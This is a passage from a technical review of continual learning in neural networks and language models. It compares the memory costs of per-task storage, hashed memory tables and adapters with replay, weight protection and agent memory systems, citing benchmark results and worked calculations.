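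The simplest fallback is to use the frozen backbone alone when no bucket fits well, as GRACE does when a query is outside every key's radius. This avoids wrong changes to the output but loses any new knowledge that would have helped. Suppose the right bucket is 95% accurate, a wrong one always fails, and the backbone alone is 60% accurate. If the system chooses the right bucket with probability p, its expected accuracy using the chosen bucket is 0.95p. It should use the bucket only if p is above 0.60/0.95, or about 63%. This rule requires accurate estimates of p, and overconfident networks can make those estimates far too high.

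## How much memory does separation cost, and what happens when it runs out?

Even a system that always selects the right bucket has to store all the others. Depending on the method, a new task can require a few hundred bytes or many times the size of the original network.

### Growth per task

A network with 1,000 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, for example, has two matrices of a million weights each. So N = 2 million, and at four bytes per weight the network takes up 8 megabytes (MB). The table below shows what six methods would store for T tasks, and how many weights each would use to process one input from task 10. It leaves out the output layers, which are small, and the gated linear network's hyperplanes, which a program can regenerate from a random seed.

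| Method | Stored for T tasks | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | Weights used per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full copy per task | TN weights | 80 MB | 800 MB | 2 million |
| Progressive columns | TN + T(T − 1)N/4 weights | 260 MB | 20,600 MB | 65 million |
| PackNet, pruning 75% each time | N weights, plus a task number for each | 9 MB | No weights left | 1.9 million |
| One mask per task | N weights + TN bits | 10.5 MB | 33 MB | Up to 2 million |
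| One rank-8 adapter per task | N + 32,000T weights | 9.3 MB | 20.8 MB | 2.03 million |
| Gated linear network, m-bit addresses | 2<sup>m</sup>N weights | 512 MB (m = 6) | 512 MB (m = 6) | 2 million |

Progressive networks grow fastest because every new column needs a million connections from each earlier one. The 100th column would have 2 million weights of its own and 99 million connections from earlier columns.

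PackNet adds no weights, so it eventually runs out. If it prunes a fraction p of the available weights at each stage, then

$$\text{free after task }k=Np^k,\qquad \text{kept by task }k=N(1-p)\,p^{k-1}$$

With p = 0.75, the first task keeps 500,000 weights and the tenth about 37,500. After the 51st, less than one free weight remains. A designer who knew the number of tasks in advance could divide the weights evenly, giving each of 100 tasks 20,000.

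A mask takes one bit per weight, or 0.25 MB here, while a rank-8 adapter takes 0.13 MB. For an n-by-n matrix, the two take the same space when the adapter's rank is n/64, which is 64 in a layer 4,096 units wide.

Random gates and sign-flipping keys use the least memory, at 2,000 bits (250 bytes) per task in this network. But they don't keep tasks fully separate, because training on one task can still change weights that other tasks use.

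A gated linear network's size doesn't depend on the number of tasks, but each extra address bit doubles it. Six bits take as much memory as 64 full copies of the weights. In return, the network needs no task labels.

### Stored weights and used weights

A method's memory use can grow without increasing its computation. A system with 100 full copies of a network runs only one of them for each input. A progressive network runs its earlier columns along with the newest one, so it gets slower as it grows.

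The gap between stored and used parameters is especially wide in Wu's experiment with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Each LoRA adapter had 2.79 billion weights because it covered all the model's experts, but the model used only 80.2 million of them for any one token. The model's word-sequence table holds 51.2 billion numbers, and the model reads 2,560 of them per token.

Keeping the seven language adapters separate would take 19.5 billion weights, or 39 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes each. The table rows that changed over the seven languages contain about 107 million numbers, or 0.2 GB.

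### How full a hashed table gets

A hashed table has a fixed number of rows, R. Suppose n different contexts each select one row at random. A given row escapes all of them with probability (1 − 1/R)<sup>n</sup>, so the expected share of occupied rows is

$$1-\left(1-\frac1R\right)^n\approx1-e^{-n/R}$$

This is also the chance that the next new context selects a row that some earlier context already uses.

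| Contexts per row (n/R) | Occupied rows | Average contexts per occupied row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1.27 |
| 1 | 63% | 1.58 |
| 2 | 86% | 2.31 |
| 5 | 99% | 5.03 |

A hashed table runs out of room gradually. Collisions start early and become more common as contexts are added. With a million rows, 1,177 contexts give an even chance that at least two share a row. When there are as many contexts as rows, most new contexts collide, even though 37% of the rows are still empty.

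A memory table indexed by token sequences can't be made large enough to avoid collisions. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token sequences, but Cheng and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter Engram model had a table size of about 2.3 million. Engram merges equivalent tokens, which reduces the number of possible pairs by 41% but still leaves more than 9 billion.

Several hash heads make complete collisions rare. A designer can split each long row into eight short ones and give each head its own table of R short rows, which takes no extra memory. If each table is 39% occupied, all eight of a new context's rows are already occupied only 0.39<sup>8</sup>, or 0.05%, of the time, but at least one is occupied 98% of the time. Using several heads therefore helps the model tell contexts apart, but makes writing one context more likely to change at least one other.

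### Common rows in the Qwen table

Wu's seven languages changed 666,747 of the table's 320,001,536 rows, or 0.21%. Each token reads 16 rows. If reads were independent and spread evenly over the table, the chance of reading at least one changed row would be

$$1-(1-0.0020836)^{16}\approx3.3\%$$

for one token, and

$$1-(1-0.0020836)^{16\times128}\approx98.6\%$$

for a prompt of 128 tokens. Changing one row in 480 would therefore break the no-change guarantee for nearly every prompt of that length, even though the average prompt would read only about four changed rows.

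The hash spreads different sequences evenly over the rows, but in real text some sequences occur far more often than others. Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, counted sequences in 95 million tokens of educational web text. The 100,000 most common two-token sequences accounted for about 55% of all two-token lookups, and the 100,000 most common three-token sequences accounted for about 23% of three-token lookups.

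A changed row therefore matters in proportion to how often the model reads it. If the model reads a row for 1% of tokens, changing that row alone affects 72% of 128-token prompts. Changing 1,000 rows that are each read for one token in ten million affects about 1.3%. This is why general text can miss most of the rows changed for a new language, while prompts in the same format as the training examples use changed rows every time.

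Real shared wording also explains most of the overlap between Wu's languages. Each later language shared between 1,277 and 4,911 rows with earlier ones, which is more than chance collisions can explain. Learning the largest language changed 149,809 rows. Even if all 666,747 changed rows had belonged to other languages, it would have shared only about 312 rows with them by chance. A larger table would remove many of the chance collisions but none of the sharing that comes from identical words.

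Cai and colleagues prove a related result for memories that add up the vectors of the sequences they read. If editing changes sequence j's vector by u<sub>j</sub>, and unrelated text uses that sequence with probability p<sub>j</sub>, then the average squared change in the memory's output on unrelated text is at most

$$s\sum_j p_j\lVert u_j\rVert^2$$

where s is the largest number of edited sequences that one position can use. Changing a vector that one position in 100 uses by a length of 1 adds as much to this limit as changing a vector that one position in a million uses by a length of 100. EngramEdit's stronger penalties on short and common sequences follow from this.

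### Noise in superposed weights

Parameter superposition has no rows to fill, but every added task makes retrieval noisier. For K tasks and a layer with M inputs, the noise grows with the square root of the number of other tasks:

$$\frac{\text{typical noise}}{\text{correct output}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{M}}$$

In a layer with 1,000 inputs, the noise is about 3% of the correct output with two tasks, 9% with ten and 31% with 100. With 1,001 tasks, the noise is as large as the correct output.

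Storing twice as many tasks at the same noise level requires layers that are twice as wide, which have four times as many weights. Limiting the noise to 10% with 100 tasks would take about 9,900 inputs per layer. A square matrix with that many inputs has 98 million weights, almost as many as 100 separate 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. Superposition therefore saves memory mainly when a network tolerates more noise than this, or when it needs wide layers anyway.

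### The Welch bound

Random keys aren't the only source of overlap. Once tasks outnumber the dimensions available to them, no choice of directions can keep them all at right angles. Wu applies a 1974 result by Lloyd Welch to the weight changes for m tasks. Let u<sub>a</sub> be the direction of task a's change, scaled to length 1, and let q be the number of dimensions the directions span together. The average squared dot product between two different tasks' directions is then at least

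$$\frac{m-q}{q(m-1)}$$

if m is greater than q. When m is no greater than q, the limit is zero.

The proof uses the m-by-m matrix G of all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most q of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/q, with equality when all q equal m/q. The squares of the entries of G have the same sum. The diagonal contributes m of it, and dividing the rest by m(m − 1), the number of off-diagonal entries, gives the bound.

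For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Three directions 120 degrees apart achieve it, because each pair has a dot product of −0.5, whose square is 0.25. With 2,000 tasks in 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 0.0005, or a typical dot product of about 0.022. Some overlap is unavoidable, but it can be small if it is spread evenly across pairs.

Overlapping weight changes don't always cause forgetting. The damage depends on how much old inputs point along the directions the new change acts on. A change in one direction can do great harm if many old inputs have a large component along it, while a change in many directions is harmless if the old inputs are at right angles to all of them.

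Wu's two kinds of LoRA also differ in how many dimensions they can use. A shared rank-16 adapter's total change to a matrix never exceeds rank 16, however many tasks it learns. Seven merged rank-16 adapters can reach rank 112, which leaves more room to separate the tasks, although training may not use it.

### Private rows for selected sequences

Since a few common sequences account for many reads, one remedy is to give each of them its own row. Lin tested this with Engram-Nine, which reserves rows for the 100,000 most common sequences of each length and hashes the rest. It finds the reserved rows with a minimal perfect hash function, which assigns each key in a fixed list to a different row and leaves no row unused. The function also returns a row for sequences that aren't on the list, so the system first checks the sequence against a stored fingerprint.

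Lin trained small language models with and without reserved rows on about 82 million tokens. Both versions had 314 million parameters, including 128 million in the tables. The average loss was 4.480 with reserved rows and 4.481 without them, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Reserved rows slowed the model by 11–12%.

Lin suggests that collisions may help by preventing the model from overfitting to particular sequences, but the evidence is weak. In every version Lin tracked during training, common sequences had a lower loss than rare ones at first and a higher loss later. The switch came after 2,000 to 2,750 steps with reserved rows and after 3,000 without them. But Lin measured the loss only every 250 steps, so the version with 100,000 reserved rows switched just one measurement earlier than the version with none. The versions that switched earlier also had shorter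 lists of common sequences, so "common" meant something different in them.

The experiment suggests that removing collisions among common sequences does little to improve ordinary training at this scale. It didn't test sequential training, where a collision can let new text overwrite old knowledge. Engram-Nine would also need changes for sequential training, because its perfect hash can't add phrases that become common later.

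Cai and colleagues' EngramEdit leaves the original hashed tables unchanged and stores a separate update vector for each edited sequence, which it looks up by its exact tokens. Storage therefore grows with the number of edited sequences rather than the number of possible ones. With five wordings per fact and sequences of two, three and four tokens, each fact needs at most 15 vectors, so 5,000 facts need at most 75,000.

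An exact index prevents hash collisions between edits, but it can't separate facts that use the same words. More than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions occurred when a question used an edited vector. Facts that share a sequence can also need different changes to its vector, so EngramEdit solves for all the changes together. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, solving for each wording separately reduced the success rate on the edited questions from 97.3% to 57.4%.

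### Merging and eviction

A system that has reached its storage limit can combine or remove some buckets. Merging a LoRA adapter into the backbone makes room for the next one without enlarging the model. However, the system can then switch that task's changes on and off only if it also keeps the adapter. Wu suggests merging only occasionally, once knowledge has proved stable, and testing the whole model afterwards.

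Merging works best when buckets store similar things, as when GRACE used one key for many corrections with the same answer.

A system can evict rarely used rows from fast memory by moving them to slower storage, which makes them slower to read but loses nothing, or by deleting them, which loses whatever only those rows stored. How often the system reads a row is a good basis for choosing where to keep it, but doesn't reliably show whether the row matters, because it may hold the only copy of a rare fact.

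Cheng and colleagues propose the first kind of eviction for Engram. They would keep common rows in the accelerator's memory or the computer's main memory, and rare rows on a solid-state drive.

### Storage outside the accelerator

Accelerators, the chips that run large models, have fast but expensive memory. A word-sequence table can stay in the computer's main memory instead. When Cheng and colleagues tested this with a 100-billion-parameter table, a 4-billion-parameter model slowed from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and an 8-billion-parameter model slowed from 6,316 to 6,140.

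Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, calculated that such a system must fetch about 5 kilobytes per token for each table layer, in 16 small pieces. At 70,000 tokens per second and two table layers, this comes to 0.7 GB per second, about 1% of what a modern connection can carry. Response time is a tighter limit. If the table feeds the second layer, the rows have to arrive within the roughly 56 microseconds that the first layer takes to run.

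The team then put the table in a memory pool that several servers can share through CXL, a fast hardware connection. Two test models ran 0.4% and 1.2% slower than with the table in each server's own main memory. They had no trained Engram weights, so the models fetched the rows and did the table's calculations but didn't use the results. The test therefore measures only speed. The pool is simpler because the servers only read from it. If training continued to update the table, the system would have to make sure all the servers read the same updated values.

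Solid-state drives are cheaper and slower. *TF-Engram* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to store a separate entry for each phrase instead of letting phrases share hashed rows. An extra output layer near the end of the model predicts the next token early, so the system can start fetching the entries it will probably need. The memory raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 57.6 to 59.4. The team compared it only with the original model and with LoRA, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from avoiding collisions.

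### Dividing parameters between experts and a table

If the total number of parameters is fixed, a larger table leaves fewer for the rest of the model. Cheng and colleagues measured this trade-off in mixture-of-experts models. They kept the total size and the computation per token constant, and moved some of the parameters not used for a given token from experts to an Engram table.

The loss followed a U-shaped curve. In a 9.9-billion-parameter model, it was 1.7248 with no table and 1.7109 when the table received about 20% of this budget. As the table grew further, the loss rose again, returning to about its original level when the table had 60%. A 5.7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with the best share between 20% and 25%.

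A table can supply fixed information about a phrase, but it can't replace the experts' computation. With its table switched off, a trained model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual tests and 81–93% on reading comprehension. The model had never trained without the table, so these losses may overstate how much it needs one.

The trade-off changes if there is enough main memory to enlarge the table without removing experts. With a fixed backbone, the loss kept falling as the table grew from 258,000 to 10 million slots. These experiments tested ordinary pretraining, so the best table size for continual learning could differ.

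### The cost in training examples

Separate storage also requires more data if tasks have something in common. Suppose ten tasks each need a linear model with 100 parameters, of which 90 have the same correct values in every task. In ordinary linear regression, estimating d parameters from n examples adds an error of about σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. With d<sub>s</sub> shared parameters, d<sub>p</sub> private ones and T tasks, the added error per task is

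$$\text{separate: }\sigma^2\,\frac{d_s+d_p}{n},\qquad \text{shared: }\sigma^2\left(\frac{d_s}{Tn}+\frac{d_p}{n}\right)$$

With 1,000 examples per task, the separate models have an added error of 0.1σ² and the shared ones 0.019σ². The separate models would need about 5,300 examples per task to do as well. The advantage of sharing depends on knowing which parameters the tasks have in common and learning them without forgetting. A frozen pretrained backbone provides much of this advantage because it has already learned most of what the tasks share.

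Word-sequence tables have the same problem within a single fact, because different wordings select different rows. When EngramEdit stored each CounterFact statement under its original wording alone, it succeeded on 75.0% of new wordings. Adding two extra wordings raised this to 95.2%, four to 97.0%, and eight to 97.2%. The extra wordings took little effort to produce because the model wrote them itself.

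A compromise is to share parts of rows between phrases. In Engram, phrases share parameters only when their hashes collide, regardless of meaning. *FactorEngram* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead stores a list of coefficients for each phrase and uses them to combine vectors from a dictionary that all phrases share. Related phrases can then use the same vectors, and the model can adjust how much each vector contributes based on the context.

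With a 340-million-parameter backbone, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 23.2 without a memory, 22.3 with Engram and 21.3 with FactorEngram. With a one-billion-parameter backbone, all three scored about 15.6, although FactorEngram was still better at finding facts hidden in long texts. The coefficient tables still use hashing, so longer phrases can collide.

The shared dictionary also brings back forgetting. Every phrase's output depends on it, so training it on new text would change what the model retrieves for old text. A continual learner could freeze the dictionary and train only the coefficients, but it could then store only combinations of the vectors already in the dictionary.

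## How does separate storage compare with replay and weight protection?

Most papers test a new method with their own networks, data and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. In the few studies that test several kinds of method under one protocol, the rankings depend on whether the system receives a task label.

### Twelve methods under one protocol

Van de Ven and colleagues tested twelve methods on split MNIST and on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, using similar networks and training for each method. Two of the methods gave each task its own storage, one through random gating and the other by dividing the available parameters among separate small networks. On split MNIST, the ordinary network had two hidden layers of 400 units, or about 478,000 parameters. The five separate networks each had two hidden layers of 100 units, for a combined total of about 444,000 parameters.

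The table shows final accuracy for some of the methods. "Task", "domain" and "class" are the three scenarios, and only the task scenario provides a task label at test time.

| Method | MNIST, task | MNIST, domain | MNIST, class | CIFAR-100, task | CIFAR-100, domain | CIFAR-100, class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Separate networks | 99.6% | – | – | 76.8% | – | – |
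| Random gating | 99.1% | – | – | 69.9% | – | – |
| EWC | 99.1% | 63.0% | 20.6% | 76.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6% | 71.2% | 21.9% | 78.6% | 29.5% | 25.6% |
| Replay of stored images | 99.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 76.4% | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| Brain-inspired replay | 99.6% | 97.3% | 94.4% | 79.1% | 30.3% | 25.8% |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.8% | – | – | 46.8% |
| All data at once | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |

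When the task label is given, split MNIST is too easy to rank the methods. On CIFAR-100, separate networks did about as well as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and replay of stored images. Only Learning without Forgetting and brain-inspired replay did clearly better, by about two points. Van de Ven and colleagues argue that separate networks are the right baseline whenever a task label is available, because they can't forget. A method that shares weights has to beat them to show that sharing helped.

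However, the separate networks shared their frozen image-processing layers. This may help explain why they scored within two points of training on all the data, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's separate networks for rotated digits did so badly.

Methods that performed almost equally well with a task label differed widely without one. On CIFAR-100 with the label, EWC and replay of stored images each closed 86% of the gap between no protection and training on all the data. In the class-incremental version, which has no task label, replay closed 71% of the gap and EWC closed 1%.

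Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that weight protection fails here because it doesn't let the network compare classes from different tasks. A network can learn to distinguish 0 from 1, preserve that ability perfectly while it learns to distinguish 2 from 3, and still have no basis for distinguishing 1 from 2. Replay allows that comparison by putting 1s and 2s in the same batch.

The generative classifier trains a separate generative model for each class and chooses the class whose model fits the input best. This is a form of separate storage that needs no label to select a model, because it tests each input against all of them. It was the best class-incremental method on CIFAR-100, scoring only three points below training on all the data.

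The study reports no scores for separate networks and gating without a label because it didn't give them a way to infer the task. In the class-incremental version of CIFAR-100, the wrong network always gives a wrong answer. If routing errors were independent of other errors, separate networks with 76.8% accuracy would need to select the right network 49% of the time to match replay, and 61% to match the generative classifier. The out-of-distribution detectors described earlier selected the right mask at least 65% of the time on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, though with different networks and training.

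Factory operators often know which machine or product they are monitoring, so a separate model for each is a natural baseline here too. MCML, a machine-learning research centre in Munich, describes a method called ReCL that instead uses the learning network as its own memory buffer. MCML reports large gains on public datasets and on machining data from Bosch, an engineering company. But a gain over other continual-learning methods doesn't show that one shared network is better than a separate model for each product.

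### GDumb: starting again from a small sample

In 2020, Prabhu and colleagues proposed a deliberately simple method called GDumb, short for Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner. It keeps a fixed number of training examples, balanced across classes. When the memory is full and a new class arrives, it makes room by deleting examples from the largest class. With 1,000 slots, it would hold 500 images per class after two classes and 100 per class after ten. After each task, it trains a network from scratch on only the stored examples.

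GDumb carries nothing from one task to the next in its weights. If another method stores the same examples and is no more accurate, the knowledge it preserved in its weights did not improve its accuracy. *FETCH* (2024) reports that GDumb outperformed many earlier methods. According to *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), the lesson is that continual learners need not minimise forgetting of past examples, since a network trained on the latest memory can recover all of the learners' performance.

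*Practical Recommendations for Replay-based Continual Learning Methods* (2022) argues that GDumb is not a valid continual-learning strategy, because it retrains from scratch instead of adapting. This objection matters most when a system must be usable after every task. If only the final network matters, GDumb could train once, at the end. *FETCH* raises the more basic problem that privacy rules or licences may forbid keeping the raw data.

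GDumb's success also depends on how researchers measure memory. *Dissecting Continual Learning a Structural and Data Analysis* (2023) used GDumb to test a fixed-size buffer that holds smaller versions of the images. Reducing each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 lets the buffer hold 16 times as many. Strong reductions of this kind raised final accuracy by 6% to 67% over the best earlier replay systems. Two methods that each store 1,000 images may therefore use very different amounts of memory, and comparing them at equal bytes could reverse their ranking.

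*Random Representations* also challenges the value of learned features. In online learning, where the network sees each example only once, fixed random features computed from raw pixels consistently outperformed features learned by methods designed for this setting. Like the fly model's fixed expansion, random features can't drift. Learned features change during sequential training, and in these tests they didn't improve enough to make up for the damage those changes caused.

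### Class averages on frozen features

Prompt pools face a simpler rival. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) runs every training image through a frozen pretrained model and stores only the average feature vector for each class. It then gives a test image the class with the nearest average. If f(x) is the feature vector of image x, and class y has n<sub>y</sub> training images, the average is

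$$\mu_y=\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y}f(x_i)$$

*RanPAC* (2023) describes a common version that measures nearness by the cosine of the angle between f(x) and μ<sub>y</sub>. The system can update an average after every image, without knowing when a task begins or ends.

This classifier reached 83.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, higher than most specialised methods that started from the same pretrained transformer. The prompt pool L2P scored only slightly higher, at 83.8%, although it needs gradient training and an extra run of the pretrained model for each image.

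The result shows that much of the accuracy comes from the frozen model, but accuracy also depends on how the system uses the model's features. In L2P's comparison, training only an output layer on frozen features, one task after another, gave 17.7%. That output layer is biased towards recent classes, whereas a class average changes only when an image of that class arrives. Each average is a bucket that belongs to one class, so the simple baseline is itself a kind of separate storage. It has no addresses because the system compares each image with every bucket.

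Averages discard useful information about how features vary. Suppose class A has its average at (0, 0) and class B at (1, 1), and an image has the features (2, 0). The squared distances are 4 to A and 2 to B, so B's average is nearer. But suppose that within each class the first feature has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.1. Dividing each squared difference by that feature's variance gives distances of 4/4 = 1 for A and 1/4 + 1/0.1 = 10.25 for B, so the image is much more likely to be an A. *RanPAC* cites earlier work that got consistently better results by tracking these variances and the correlations between features.

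RanPAC itself passes the frozen features through a fixed random projection, sets negative values to zero and fits the output weights by ridge regression. If h<sub>i</sub> is the resulting vector for example i and y<sub>i</sub> its target, the weights are

$$W=\Big(\sum_i h_ih_i^{\top}+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\sum_i h_iy_i^{\top}$$

where λ keeps the weights small. Both sums can grow one example at a time, and their totals don't depend on the order. In the earlier two-weight network, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) and targets 1 and 0, adding up the two tasks with λ = 0 gives the equations 2w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 1 and w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> = 1. Their solution is (0, 1), which is correct for both tasks, whereas gradient descent on A and then B ended at (0, 0.5).

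So a system can share every output weight among all its tasks, keep no old examples and still learn exactly the weights that training on all the data would have produced. This works only because the layer is linear and its inputs are frozen. The first sum also takes a lot of memory, with 100 million entries for 10,000 random features, though it doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

*Resurrecting Old Classes with New Data for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2024) objects to comparing systems that use frozen pretrained features with networks that learn their features from scratch. Frozen features work well on mainstream photographs because the pretrained model has already seen many similar ones. The paper notes that classifying by class averages matches L2P on CIFAR-100 but works poorly on the varied artistic styles of ImageNet-R. A specialised field whose images are rare in pretraining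 data may need a backbone that keeps learning, which can cause old features to drift.

One compromise, which *LoRanPAC* (2024) calls first-session adaptation, is to adapt the pretrained model on the first task only and then freeze it. Another, used in *Read Between the Layers* (2023), is to take features from several layers instead of just the last. The simple approach, classification by stored class averages, was still competitive in 2025. *Achieving Upper Bound Accuracy of Joint Training in Continual Learning* (2025) calls it promising and warns that prompts can suffer forgetting even when the backbone is frozen.

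### One hundred tasks in a language model

*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several protections against forgetting on sequences of 100 tasks. In each task, a language model had to memorise a set of questions and answers. One dataset paired random symbols, another contained invented facts, and the third contained real questions that the model had failed to answer. The model got no task label at test time and kept no old training examples.

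The team combined three protections. The first was generative replay, in which a frozen copy of the previous model produced 300 sequences for the new model to train on. The second kept the new model's predictions on current examples close to the previous model's. The third penalised changes to important weights, as EWC does. They tested each combination with one shared LoRA adapter and with a new adapter for each task, which they merged into the model afterwards.

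With different settings, this gave 90 versions. The team kept the best 45 after 10 tasks, 23 after 20 and 10 after 50. No version that used a single protection alone reached the 50-task stage. The table shows the percentage of all answers that the model still remembered at the end, averaged over the three datasets.

| Method | Answers remembered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.2% |
| Best single protection | 8.1% |
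| All three protections with merged LoRA | 34.9% |

Replay and merged LoRA produced the largest gains, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. This fits Wu's result on seven languages, where merged LoRA also led to less forgetting than a shared adapter. Neither kind of LoRA keeps the tasks separate, since merging still puts every task's changes into the same weights. The main experiments left out methods whose storage grows with the number of tasks, so they can't show whether separate adapters would have done better.

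Even the best version lost about two thirds of what it had learned. The test questions were the same as the training questions, so an ordinary database could have answered all of them by exact lookup. A designer who only needs a language model to recall facts could use such a database instead of changing the model's parameters.

### Storing text outside the model

A system can save what it learns as text, search that text when it gets a new question, and add the best matches to the model's input. The model's weights stay frozen, so nothing overwrites them. But the system still has to select the right text, and the input has limited room.

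*When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. In a simulated household, an agent first practised 200 instructions of the form "put X in Y", then 200 of the form "put a clean X in Y". It saved either full records of its actions or short general lessons drawn from them.

Without any memory, the agent succeeded on 54% of the clean-object tasks. With full records of those tasks alone, it succeeded on 80.5%. If it had first practised the simpler task of moving an object without cleaning it, it succeeded on only 71.0%, because records of the simpler task looked relevant but omitted the cleaning step. When the agent stored general lessons instead of full records, practising the simpler task first raised its success rate from 65.5% to 72.0%. Full records were therefore better when the agent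 practised one kind of task, but slightly worse when it practised both.

The agent could also appear to forget. When it learned the clean-object task first, adding memories of the simpler task lowered its success on the clean-object task by 5.5 points with full records and 3.5 points with lessons. The old text was still in the store, so the drops came from a routing error, not overwriting. They represent only a few failures, since the test sets had only 100 cases.

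Separating memories more finely didn't reliably help. In BabyAI, a simple grid world, giving each lesson its own search key increased the benefit of earlier experience from 9 points to 15, but this was because the agent started much lower. Its final success rate was 47%, compared with 55% when it stored the lessons from each attempt together and 49% with no memory.

In code repair, separating memories by task family worked better than keeping one global memory. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* that an instruction learned from one family of tasks could harm performance on others. With the same proposed instructions and the same decisions about which to keep, retrieving instructions only for the family they came from raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In 27 further pairs of runs with random task orders, separate memories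 scored on average 0.063 higher than one global memory and 0.055 higher than no memory updates, so the global memory did slightly worse than no updates. Like a network that uses task labels, this system needs to know which family a task belongs to.

### Recent agent benchmarks

Success after practice doesn't show that an agent learned, because a strong model may have been able to do the task anyway. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. If the average rewards are r<sub>with</sub> and r<sub>fresh</sub>, and the highest possible reward is r<sub>max</sub>, the normalised gain is

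$$\text{gain}=\frac{r_{\text{with}}-r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max}-r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

A system that improves from 0.4 to 0.5 when the maximum is 0.9 has a gain of 20%.

The benchmark covers six areas, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

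The next table compares five systems that all used the same model, GPT-5.4. Reward is measured relative to that model starting fresh each time.

| System | Reward | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the input | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten saved memories | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Codex, which condenses a long history | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a list of strategies | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.80 |
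| The model's own notes | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but Mem0 equalled it on gain, and the uncertainty on both systems' scores is between 6 and 9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history had the highest gain, 25.4%. Each task contains only tens of problems, and a much longer history would eventually exceed the input limit. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, so newer ones may do better.

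*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that many benchmarks put unrelated tasks in a row and so give an agent little worth remembering. It builds sequences in which solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, and compares them with ordinary sequences. The controlled sequences showed the differences between memory designs much more clearly. On ordinary sequences and unfamiliar tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

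Other recent results are similarly mixed. In *SCLATE* (2026), every memory system beat having no memory, for all ten models tested. But in 11 of 50 comparisons, an added memory system scored lower than the memory already built into the agent's software. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), the score of an agent that converts databases between formats rose from 0.141 to 0.155 as it accumulated 311 memories. The later part of this rise wasn't evidence of growing knowledge, because it coincided with a change in the agent's overall strategy and with a single example used for many tasks.

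AgentCL and Continual Learning Bench tested only systems that leave the model's weights unchanged, so their results can't be used to compare text retrieval with memory tables or adapters. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* tests both retrieval and training on news, software changes and users' personal histories. It measures whether a system can replace outdated information, combine new facts with old ones and use a fact that the question doesn't mention. Both approaches failed in systematic ways. In Wu's dialogue test, putting text in the input worked much better than using a memory table, but the test included only one table, and the component that wrote to it had not been trained to answer questions.

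### Memory, computation and old data

Methods tested under the same protocol rarely have equal resources. In van de Ven and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, replay stored 100 images per class, or 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, which take up about 31 megabytes uncompressed. The network has about 6.6 million parameters, or 27 megabytes at four bytes each, so replay's images and network together took more than twice as much storage as the separate networks. The generative methods used up to three times as many parameters as the others. Every method trained for the same number of steps, but each replay step processed extra examples.

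| Comparison | Equal memory | Equal computation | Equal access to old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks and EWC, van de Ven and colleagues | Similar network size, but EWC also stores importance values | Nearly | Yes, neither stores examples |
| Separate networks and replay, van de Ven and colleagues | No | No | No |
| GDumb and other replay methods | Only if their buffers take up the same number of bytes | No, GDumb retrains from scratch | Yes, if their buffers are the same |
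| Class averages and L2P | Nearly, since both add little to the backbone | No, L2P needs more | Yes, neither stores images |
| Merged and shared LoRA, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Nearly, with the same protections | Yes |
| Memory systems in Continual Learning Bench | No | No, but it reports the cost | Same experience, but each keeps different parts |
| Separate and global text memory in code repair | Yes, in the controlled test | Nearly | Yes |

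Replay's buffer gives it an advantage over separate networks on CIFAR-100, but separate networks receive a label that replay can do without. A 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues describes the aim of continual learning as finding the best trade-off between performance and resources, where the importance of each resource depends on the problem. A hospital that isn't allowed to keep patient records can't use a replay buffer of any size, while a company that already stores all its data may care only about the cost of training.
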